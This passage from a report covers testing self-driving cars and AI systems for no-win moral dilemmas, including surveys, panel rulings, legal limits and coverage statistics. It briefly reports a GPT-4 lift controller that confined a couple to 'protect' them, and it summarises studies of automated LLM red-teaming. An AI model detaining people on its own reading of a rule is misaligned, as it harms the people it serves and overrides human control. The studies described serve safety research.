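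Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had moved sliders to show how much each factor should count. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. But they chose equal treatment for social status, although their earlier choices had favoured high-status people.

The sliders avoid the loaded word, but each started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which could have drawn people towards repeating those choices. The Moral Machine's format has the opposite fault to Bigman and Gray's, because nobody could say outright that age should not count. The dispute leaves the true level of support for equality uncertain, but it suggests some precautions. Testers should describe every option with the same verbs, offer "this should make no difference" as an answer,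 and give two fair wordings to different halves of the group. If the majority changes with the wording, the testers have not yet learned enough to write a rule.

### How often people reverse their own answers

Most surveys ask each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

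In one of the harder pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years, had waited seven, and could work longer hours afterwards. The patients also differed in weight and in how many elderly relatives depended on them. The first patient was chosen 63 per cent of the time.

People departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on pairs like this, and about 1 per cent of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

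Carelessness does not seem to explain the unstable answers. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and leaving out the quickest answers did not make the rest more stable. The number of details to compare did not explain the instability either, since answers about one pair of patients were 99 per cent stable even though the patients differed in five ways.

Difficulty was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues did not ask people how hard they found each pair. They estimated it by fitting a standard model of choice to each person's answers:

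$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_j \beta_j\,(A_j - B_j)$$

P(A) is the chance of choosing patient A, A_j and B_j are the patients' values for feature j, and β_j is the weight the person gives that feature. If the right-hand side is 2, the model predicts that the person will choose A 88 per cent of the time. If it is zero, the patients' scores are equal and the model predicts that the person will choose A half the time. The researchers found that people changed their answers more often when the two scores were close. They calculated the scores from the same people's answers, so the gap between scores is not an independent measure of how hard each choice felt.

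They also fitted a separate model to each session to predict choices for every possible pair. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement came from the small amount of data in a session, since even a simulated person who followed one fixed rule reached only 89 per cent agreement. The rest suggests that people's priorities shift from day to day.

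This is a problem for no-win cases. Testers have already removed the options that are worse for everyone, and if they then choose cases people disagree on, they will probably get many that individuals also find hard. But a split vote can also come from two groups who are each quite sure.

Repeating the question shows whether a group's verdict is stable, which matters most for small groups. Suppose 13 people split 8 to 5, and each has an independent 14 per cent chance of answering differently next time. The majority would reverse about 18 per cent of the time. In a survey of 1,000 people with the same split, it would almost never reverse. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not measure how stable the group's verdict was.

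### What deliberation might improve

A large survey gives a more stable overall result, but a small panel can discuss each case. In a study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants typically took six or seven seconds to judge a hard pair. The researchers cite work suggesting that difficult choices need not produce uncertain answers if people have enough time to think. A panel that spends 20 minutes on a case can correct misunderstandings, look for a third option, and hear from people who would bear the risk.

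There is little evidence that this leads to more stable judgments. He and colleagues mention an experiment in which people chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them personally. Participants became more concerned about fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off. This shows that thinking about a question differently can change people's answers, but not that the new answers last.

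Discussion could also make people more confident without making them more consistent, or lead them to follow whoever speaks best. Testers can check for both problems by collecting private answers before the discussion, right after it, and two weeks later. A control group that reads the same material without discussing it would show how much of any improvement comes from the information alone.

### Four ways to record a ruling

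The simplest way to record a judgment is to add a new priority to a rulebook. As described earlier, however, the priority then applies even when the risks are very unequal. A threshold avoids this problem, but testers have to ask about several versions of the case to find it. Faulhaber and colleagues varied the number of people in the road and found the point at which drivers switched to the pavement. Changing only 2.6 per cent of the choices would have made every participant consistent with a single switching point.

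A panel's rulings can also serve as precedents. Yu and colleagues describe MoralDM, which combines fixed moral rules with comparisons between a new case and similar resolved ones. With GenEth, ethicists rate how far each action satisfies or violates a set of duties and say which action is better, and the program searches for a general principle that fits their verdicts. A car has no time to search through old cases in an emergency, so engineers would have to do this work beforehand. They could also keep each ruling as a test that every later version of the software must pass.

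The fourth form is an entry that also records how far people agreed. Beltoft and colleagues propose this for the written constitutions that guide language models. They would mark every provision in one of three ways:

- A provision is settled if deliberation has led to wording that nobody seriously objects to.
- It is contested if a disagreement remains after informed discussion, divides social groups and not just individuals, and concerns values instead of facts.
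- It is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave the answer to be worked out in use, for example because the law differs between countries.

A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supported each and why. The same people should draft all the versions, because a separate group might write the minority version less well. When a contested provision applies, a language model could present the range of views, follow the main version by default, or pass the decision to a person, but a self-driving car about to crash can only follow a default.

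Beltoft and colleagues tested the process with simulated agents. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith. The simulation provides little evidence about whether real people would agree on which provisions are contested.

### Borrowing from the law to handle ambiguity

Even a settled rule can be ambiguous. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. After the model received news that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It later released them under a different interpretation of the same rule, in which keeping them there was more harmful than letting them go.

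Courts and legislatures have several ways to deal with this, and He and colleagues suggest equivalents for AI:

| Legal practice | Possible use with rulings on no-win cases |
|---|---|
| Agencies and legislatures clarify unclear laws | Rewrite a rule when careful readers apply it differently |
| Courts strike down rules that are absurd or too vague | Reject a draft that gives engineers no usable instruction |
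| Higher laws override lower ones | Check each ruling against traffic and approval law |
| Courts follow earlier decisions | Treat similar cases alike unless there is a stated reason not to |
| Judges use agreed principles of interpretation | Tell readers in advance how to treat exceptions and undefined words |

When two legal provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, courts may give effect to neither. That principle would work badly here because it would leave a car with no instruction in the situation the panel was meant to resolve.

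He and colleagues tested the first and last of these practices on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Both practices made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent. Consistency is useful, but the interpreters could still agree on a reading that the people who made the rule would reject.

### What German and European rules already decide

Germany's ethics commission reported in 2017 that true dilemmas depend on the specific situation and that nobody can program an answer that is ethically beyond question. The commission still set limits, and a 2021 act and a 2022 decree turned some of them into law. The European Union has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

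| Question | Ethics commission | German law | EU approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the car weigh personal characteristics, such as age? | No | No, when lives are at risk either way | No, when lives are at risk either way |
| May it put passengers ahead of people outside? | People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved | No | No |
| May it hit fewer people to save more? | It must not offset victims against one another, but programming that reduces injuries overall may be justifiable | Not stated | Not stated |
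| Should it consider how vulnerable people are? | No separate rule | No separate rule | It should |

The EU rules also require a car to minimise risks to its passengers and other road users. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds requirements for automated valet parking but does not change these clauses.

A panel in the EU therefore need not settle the dispute over children and elderly people, because a manufacturer could not lawfully use the answer. Whether a car may consider the number of people at risk is still open. The commission's members disagreed about it, and the German act left out their ban on offsetting victims. The law also forbids a car from ranking people outside it below its passengers, but leaves open whether the car must treat the two groups equally or may favour those outside.

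### One case from question to written rule

The following figures are invented. Traffic blocks the other lanes, so when the cyclist falls, the car can only brake fully or more gently. Gentler braking gives the cyclist a 30 per cent risk of serious injury and the motorcyclist 4 per cent. Full braking reduces the cyclist's risk to 2 per cent but raises the motorcyclist's to 15 per cent. The passenger is safe either way.

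The testers first check the law. Personal characteristics are irrelevant, so the description leaves out everyone's age and sex. The rule about passengers does not decide the case. Both riders are vulnerable, but the motorcyclist is following too closely, which would count in favour of full braking under the Ford and Stanford principles. The testers tell the panel about the following distance and let it decide how much that matters.

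They then recruit 100 people, including cyclists and motorcyclists, and show them a replay with the risks beside it. Half read "the car brakes fully, which leaves the motorcyclist with a 15 in 100 chance of serious injury". The other half read the same facts as chances of avoiding serious injury. Participants can also say that either action is acceptable, or suggest a different one. The two wordings produce similar results, and nobody finds a better option.

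To find a threshold, the testers repeat the question with higher risks to the motorcyclist. The fifth column shows how many people changed their answer between the last two rounds.

| Motorcyclist's risk if the car brakes fully | Chose full braking before discussion | After discussion | Two weeks later | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85 | 93 | 92 | 3 |
| 30% | 66 | 86 | 87 | 7 |
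| 45% | 52 | 54 | 47 | 25 |
| 60% | 31 | 12 | 11 | 5 |

Full braking always lowers the cyclist's risk by 28 percentage points. At 30 per cent, it raises the motorcyclist's risk by 26 points, slightly less than the cyclist gains. At 60 per cent, it raises the risk by 56 points, which is twice the gain. Opinion is clear and steady at both levels, and the remaining dissenters say they can accept the result. The panel marks two provisions as settled:

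1. Brake fully if this lowers the risk to the person ahead by at least as much as it raises the risk to the rider behind.
2. Brake more gently if full braking would raise the rider's risk by at least twice as much as it lowers the other person's.

The range in between is harder to classify. The vote is nearly even, and a quarter of the panel changed sides within two weeks. The provision would count as contested if motorcyclists had consistently wanted gentler braking and cyclists full braking. But opinion is equally divided within both groups, so the provision does not meet Beltoft and colleagues' second condition. Leaving it underdetermined would return the decision to the engineers. The panel instead sets a review date and adopts full braking as a provisional default, because drivers and riders are supposed to keep a safe distance.

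The car's instruction then fits on one line. If full braking lowers the risk to the person ahead by C and raises the rider's by M, the car brakes fully unless

$$M \ge 2C$$

The labels show a later panel which part of the rule had firm support and which was close to a guess, but they don't change what the car does.

Before adopting the rule, the testers give it to several engineers with 20 new scenes. The engineers disagree about whether "the rider behind" includes somebody on an electric scooter, and whether to add the risks when a motorcycle carries two people. The panel decides that scooters count and that the car should use the higher of the two people's risks. The panel also has to consider cases where the cyclist's risk is much lower, since it has seen only one level so far. If full braking would reduce that risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and raise the motorcyclist's by 3 percentage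 points, the rule requires full braking. If most of the panel would prefer gentler braking there, the rule needs a different threshold for small risks.

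## What the search misses and how to measure coverage

The number of dilemmas a search finds depends on how long the program ran, where it started and what its score rewarded, so a search that finds fifty may have missed others. Suppose a second team searches the same simulator with a different method and also finds fifty, but only ten appear on both lists. The known total is then ninety, and the second search has found one in five of the dilemmas on the first list. If it also found one in five of all dilemmas, there would be about 250. The true total is probably higher, because different searches tend to find the same easy cases, and both searches would miss anything absent from the simulator they share.

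### Parameters, scenario types and moral conflicts

Coverage is the share of important situations that a set of tests has reached. To calculate it, testers need a list of those situations, and the result depends heavily on what they put on the list.

Many testers list parameters, such as speed and road grip, and divide each into ranges. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) did this in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* for a car approaching a T-junction where a lorry blocks the main road. They ran 1,880 simulations and reported 100 per cent coverage of both the hazards and the parameter ranges. The results are useful for that junction, where emergency steering avoided 81 per cent of collisions, but the 100 per cent covers only the hazards and ranges the researchers listed. A pedestrian behind the lorry could turn the same scene into a dilemma without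 changing the coverage figure.

Reaching a parameter range once also shows little about what usually happens in it. By a formula that Arab and colleagues give, testers need n independent tests to estimate the success rate in one combination of ranges to within ε, with a chance δ of being wrong:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With both set at 5 per cent, n is 738, so 1,880 simulations would be enough for only two combinations. Testers often save effort by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. This can miss dilemmas such as the narrow street at the start of this report, which needs a pedestrian, a cyclist and parked vans at once. A set of tests can include each pair of these without ever including all three together.

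Scenario types describe what happens, such as a car cutting in or two vehicles meeting head-on. Kinds of moral conflict describe who would be hurt under each option and how the danger arose. One simple list has five groups: pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, the car's passengers and people in other vehicles. Pairing people from these groups, including people from the same group, gives 15 conflicts. Dividing each conflict by whether the danger was someone else's mistake, the car's mistake or nobody's fault gives 45 kinds. Fifty dilemmas that all set a careless pedestrian against a passenger cover only one of the 45, even if each has a different speed, road and type of weather.

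For language models, Zhang and colleagues' search for value conflicts covered only 2.7 per cent of the possible pairs of values. The list of values came from conversations, so the search also could not include any value that did not appear in them.

A simulator can't produce anything its designers did not represent. If it has no ambulances, it can't produce the conflict between letting an ambulance through and stopping at a red light. More runs would raise the parameter coverage but still miss this conflict. Testers should list what the simulator leaves out, such as animals or police officers directing traffic, and mark conflicts involving them as not searched.

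### Comparing tests with real traffic

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures proposed by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is the share of a car's intended operating conditions that a set of recorded scenarios covers. The second is the share of real driving data that fits the categories in a scenario catalogue. The second measure can reveal gaps in the catalogue, because a team may have tested every category in it and still have no category for much of what happens on the road.

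*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a point, and lines show who is ahead of, behind, beside or coming towards whom. A program then searches the graph for 18 patterns defined by hand. Mühlenstädt and Bause ran it on 17,000 scenes recorded in US cities and 2,050 from the CARLA simulator. The patterns covered 62 per cent of the points, and several were much rarer in the simulator than on the road.

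| Pattern | Real scenes (%) | Simulated scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead moves out of the lane at an intersection | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| One vehicle following another, with nobody else nearby | 31.8 | 42.3 |

The first row matters for dilemmas because a vehicle that moves out of the lane can suddenly reveal a person or an obstacle. Only about six simulated scenes had this pattern at an intersection, so a search would have had very few examples to start from. There were also gaps within common patterns. In one such pattern, the simulator had too few vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 m/s in the next lane.

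The method's four relations describe positions in lanes, so no pattern covers a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, which could help testers find scenes unlike anything on the list.

Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, reduced the time it takes to label recorded scenes by type of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. They used 68 types from a large US study of everyday driving. Of their 90,000 scenes, 10,000 were already labelled. They trained a large vision-language model on those and used it to label the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce the large model's labels from sensor data that the car's software had already processed. On a scale where 1 means no errors, SCOUT scored 0.80 and the large model 0.84. SCOUT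 took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. At those speeds, SCOUT would label 90,000 scenes in about eight days and the large model in 72.

Labelling errors matter most for rare conflict types. If a labelling program wrongly reported one type in one scene in 1,000, it would find 90 examples in 90,000 scenes even if that conflict had never occurred. People should check a sample of the scenes behind each rare label. The labels describe how paths cross, not who is at risk, so testers would still need separate labels for moral conflicts. Labelling 1,000 scenes by hand, at 10 to 15 minutes each, would take 170 to 250 hours.

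### What no hits in 10,000 draws would show

Random draws can limit how often no-win situations occur, which coverage alone can't do. Suppose testers draw 10,000 scenes independently from real operating conditions and find that none is no-win. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such scenes are no-win.

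That is a weak limit for driving. If each scene lasts ten seconds, it allows one no-win situation every nine hours on the road. The drifting driver in the section on realism leads to a no-win situation about once in a billion miles. At 30 mph, testers would need about 36 billion ten-second scenes without such a situation to show that it was rarer than that.

The draws also have to be independent. If the 10,000 scenes are clips from 200 drives, clips from the same drive may share a street, the weather and the traffic. A cautious tester would count drives instead, and could say only that fewer than 1.5 per cent of drives contain a no-win situation.

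An adversarial search selects scenes for their danger rather than at random, so finding 50 dilemmas in 10,000 scenes does not show that one real scene in 200 is a dilemma. A search that finds none may still have missed dilemmas, because it may have spent most of its time on one unpromising junction.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe a way to connect tests of separate scenario types to real conditions:

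$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, w_i$$

Here w_i is the share of real scenes that belong to type i, θ_i is the failure rate within that type, and θ is the overall rate. The same sum works for no-win situations. If narrow streets make up 5 per cent of scenes and 1 in 1,000 of those is no-win, they contribute 5 in 100,000 to the overall rate. Within each type, testers must draw scenes at their real frequencies or correct for the difference. The types must also cover every real scene. If 1 per cent of real scenes fit no type on the list, the sum leaves them out, and they could raise the overall rate by up to 1 in 100.

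### Estimating how many kinds are still missing

Even when a search can't show how common dilemmas are, it can give some idea of how many new kinds it would find if it continued. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Each software test is like an animal caught in a survey, and the program's behaviour is its species. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) gives the usual estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. For the chance that the next find belongs to a new type, it is

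$$U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where n is the number of finds so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If 60 of 1,000 found cases belong to types seen once, about 6 per cent of further finds by the same method would be new types, or one in every 17. To see why, imagine removing one of the 1,000 cases at random and finding it again last. It would be new only if no other case shared its type, which is true of 60 of them.

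*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also uses f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice, to predict what a longer search would find. A standard estimate of the number of unseen types is

$$f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If 30 types appeared twice, this gives 60 unseen types. The expected number of new types in m further finds is then

$$f_0\left[1-\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n f_0+f_1}\right)^m\right]$$

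Another 1,000 finds should include about 38 of the 60 missing types. The estimate of 60 is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because types that are extremely difficult to find have little effect on the counts.

The 6 per cent applies to further finds by the same method, and does not mean that the team has found 94 per cent of all types. The estimate also assumes that the method keeps sampling in the same way. An adaptive search often returns to areas where it has already found cases, which can make it look more complete than it is. If it adds 2,000 near-copies of common cases, the estimate falls from 6 to 2 per cent even though the search has found no new types. Testers can reduce this problem by restarting the search many times and counting each type only once per run.

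They should also fix the list of types before counting. If every small difference creates a new type, nearly every case will be the only one of its type and the estimate will approach 100 per cent. If the types are very broad, the estimate may fall to zero after an hour.

### When to stop searching

A simple rule is to stop searching when coverage stops rising. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for simulators in which a generative model reacts to the car as it drives. Over a recent batch of runs, coverage must have almost stopped growing, new kinds of valid failure must have become rare, and the margin of error on the failure rate must be small. Faulty scenes must also be uncommon, and no required category may have an unresolved gap.

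Their method records what the tester requested, what the simulator produced, and how much of that was valid evidence. A tester might ask for a pedestrian on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars. In the main experiment, the simulator produced everything the team requested in 304 of 360 attempts and part of it in the other 56. In a search for no-win situations, valid evidence would have to pass the acceptance checks described earlier. If a team requested all 45 kinds of conflict on the simple list, got 30 and accepted 9, its valid coverage would be 9 of 45, or 20 per cent.

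A stuck search can also meet this rule, so testers should try a different method before stopping. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much risk remains, which coverage does not measure. They cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many such faults could improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

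They illustrate this with a system whose failures all come from one fault. If the fault causes a failure in a share q of real scenes, the expected failure rate after t random tests, with the fault fixed if a test reveals it, is

$$q(1-q)^t$$

After t tests in a directed search, the expected failure rate is q(1 − d)^t, where q is the share of random scenes in which the fault occurs and d is the chance that one test reveals it. For dilemmas, the equivalent of an unfixed fault is a conflict for which nobody has chosen a response. If q is 1 in 1,000 and the team runs 1,000 tests, random testing lowers the expected rate to 0.37 per 1,000 scenes. A directed search lowers it to 0.007 if d is 0.5 per cent, but only to 0.82 if d is 0.02 per cent. Testers rarely know d, so they have good reason to run some of their tests on random scenes.

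### Estimating the remaining risk

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in a car has broken. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that testers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

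Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examine how much driving this takes. If the highest acceptable rate is A events per mile and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the required distance without an event is

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A}$$

With α at 5 per cent, this is about 3/A. If an event occurs, the test fails, and the team can't drive further to make up for it, because that would give a dangerous system extra chances to pass by luck. A plan that allows one event from the start needs about 4.7/A.

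These distances quickly become impractical, so Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce them. All had significant gaps or weaknesses, and none could fully replace field testing. One method estimates how often a trigger occurs and how often it leads to harm, much like the earlier formula for cases per mile.

Suppose a car drives 18 million miles without an oncoming driver drifting into its lane. This shows with 97.5 per cent confidence that such drifts happen less than once in 5 million miles. Testers then examine 1,000 independent drifts in realistic surroundings and find a good option in every one. With the same confidence, fewer than 0.37 per cent of drifts lead to a no-win situation. Together, the results show with at least 95 per cent confidence that drifts lead to a no-win situation no more than about once in 1.4 billion miles. Showing this by driving alone would take about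 4 billion miles without such a situation. The combined result covers only drifting drivers, and it depends on how well the test surroundings match those of real drifts.

In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat*, nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries said they had no established way to tell when their test scenarios covered enough situations or were realistic enough. Some used fixed requirements or coverage figures, while others relied partly on experience. Time and money also limited how much they tested. One practitioner described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, so other companies may have better methods.

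*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industry testing, included only one study on the completeness of testing for end-to-end driving systems. Practitioners considered that study's approach highly relevant, but they still had to define a coverage target and work out how much coverage was achievable.

### Loss of variety in red-teaming

An automated red-teamer can become more successful while testing a narrower range of behaviour. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attacking models in three runs and measured how much their inputs for the same goal differed. By the end, the inputs had only 61 to 63 per cent of their initial diversity, while the models' success rates had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell, so an early check would have been misleading.

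Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AUTOPI* that a success rate can hide what a red-teamer left untested, and that earlier studies each measured diversity against their own list of strategies. Coverage figures from different lists are hard to compare. A team that covers 45 per cent of a list of 80 strategies has found 36, twice as many as a team that covers 90 per cent of a list of 20.

A search for dilemmas could narrow in the same way if it were rewarded for every dilemma it produced. Testers should therefore count the kinds of conflict as well as the cases, and publish the list of kinds they use.

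Developers can also test the list by collecting hard cases from people who have not seen it, such as nurses, teachers and customer-service staff. If 8 of 100 cases don't fit any kind on the list, the list probably misses about 4 to 15 per cent of the cases such people would report. Cases written by another language model would be a weaker test, because they might have the same gaps as the search.

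### What a team can claim after a search

To report its results honestly, a team needs to state which scenes it examined and how well it could recognise a no-win situation. Testers can measure their recognition rate by hiding known no-win situations among the random scenes. If they recognise only 80 per cent of these, the limit of 3 in 10,000 rises to about 3.7 in 10,000.

With invented figures, a carmaker might report the following:

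- Among 10,000 independent scenes from one year's driving in one city, testers found no no-win situations. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 4 in 10,000 such scenes are no-win, after allowing for the cases that testers fail to recognise.
- A separate adversarial search found 50 dilemmas, covering 22 of the 45 kinds on a published list. Nine kinds appeared only once, so about 18 per cent of further finds by the same method would be new kinds.
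- The simulator had no ambulances, animals or police officers, so the search did not cover conflicts that involve them.

The carmaker could not claim to have prepared the car for half of all dilemmas, because the 22 kinds might account for nearly all the dilemmas its cars will meet, or for very few. The company should also state its threshold for serious harm.

### Monitoring and reporting after deployment

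*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards before release may be too expensive if there are very many rare ones. For example, if 10,000 kinds of dilemma each arose once in a billion miles, a dilemma would occur every 100,000 miles on average. A search that found 1,000 of these kinds would leave 90 per cent of cases without a considered response. The paper therefore treats monitoring on the road as essential. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring, and Betschinske and colleagues note that it can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk at release was accurate.

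Crash reports miss dilemmas that end without a crash, so cars should also save data from the seconds before and after any hard braking or sudden swerve, and from any moment when the software rates every option as seriously harmful or as breaking an important rule. The record should include the options the software considered, the risk it estimated for each, and the rule it applied. Testers can then search for a better option that the software missed, and add the case to later tests. Collecting these records takes some preparation. One practitioner in *In the Driver's Seat* described difficulty getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions.

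For a language model, developers could combine users' reports with a random sample of conversations, where privacy terms allow it. The reports may reveal unexpected kinds of conflict, but only the random sample can show how common they are. Reviewers would need to check whether the model could have given an acceptable reply in each apparent conflict.

Monitoring can also take a long time. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month, a case that arises once in 50 million miles will take five months to appear on average and has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within 15 months. For a case that arises once in a billion miles, the fleet would need 25 years for the same chance. Ten similar fleets that shared their reports would need two and a half years. This is a strong reason to require companies to report such cases in a common format. The rates will also change with new software, new roads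 and new kinds of vehicle, so older miles become less useful as evidence.

Before release, the team should decide which results would make it reopen a ruling or restrict where the car drives. Suppose the team expected one case of a certain kind in 50 million miles and the fleet met four. If the estimate was right, the chance of four or more was about 2 per cent. The team should then check whether the estimate was wrong or conditions had changed, and could lower the car's speed in similar places in the meantime.
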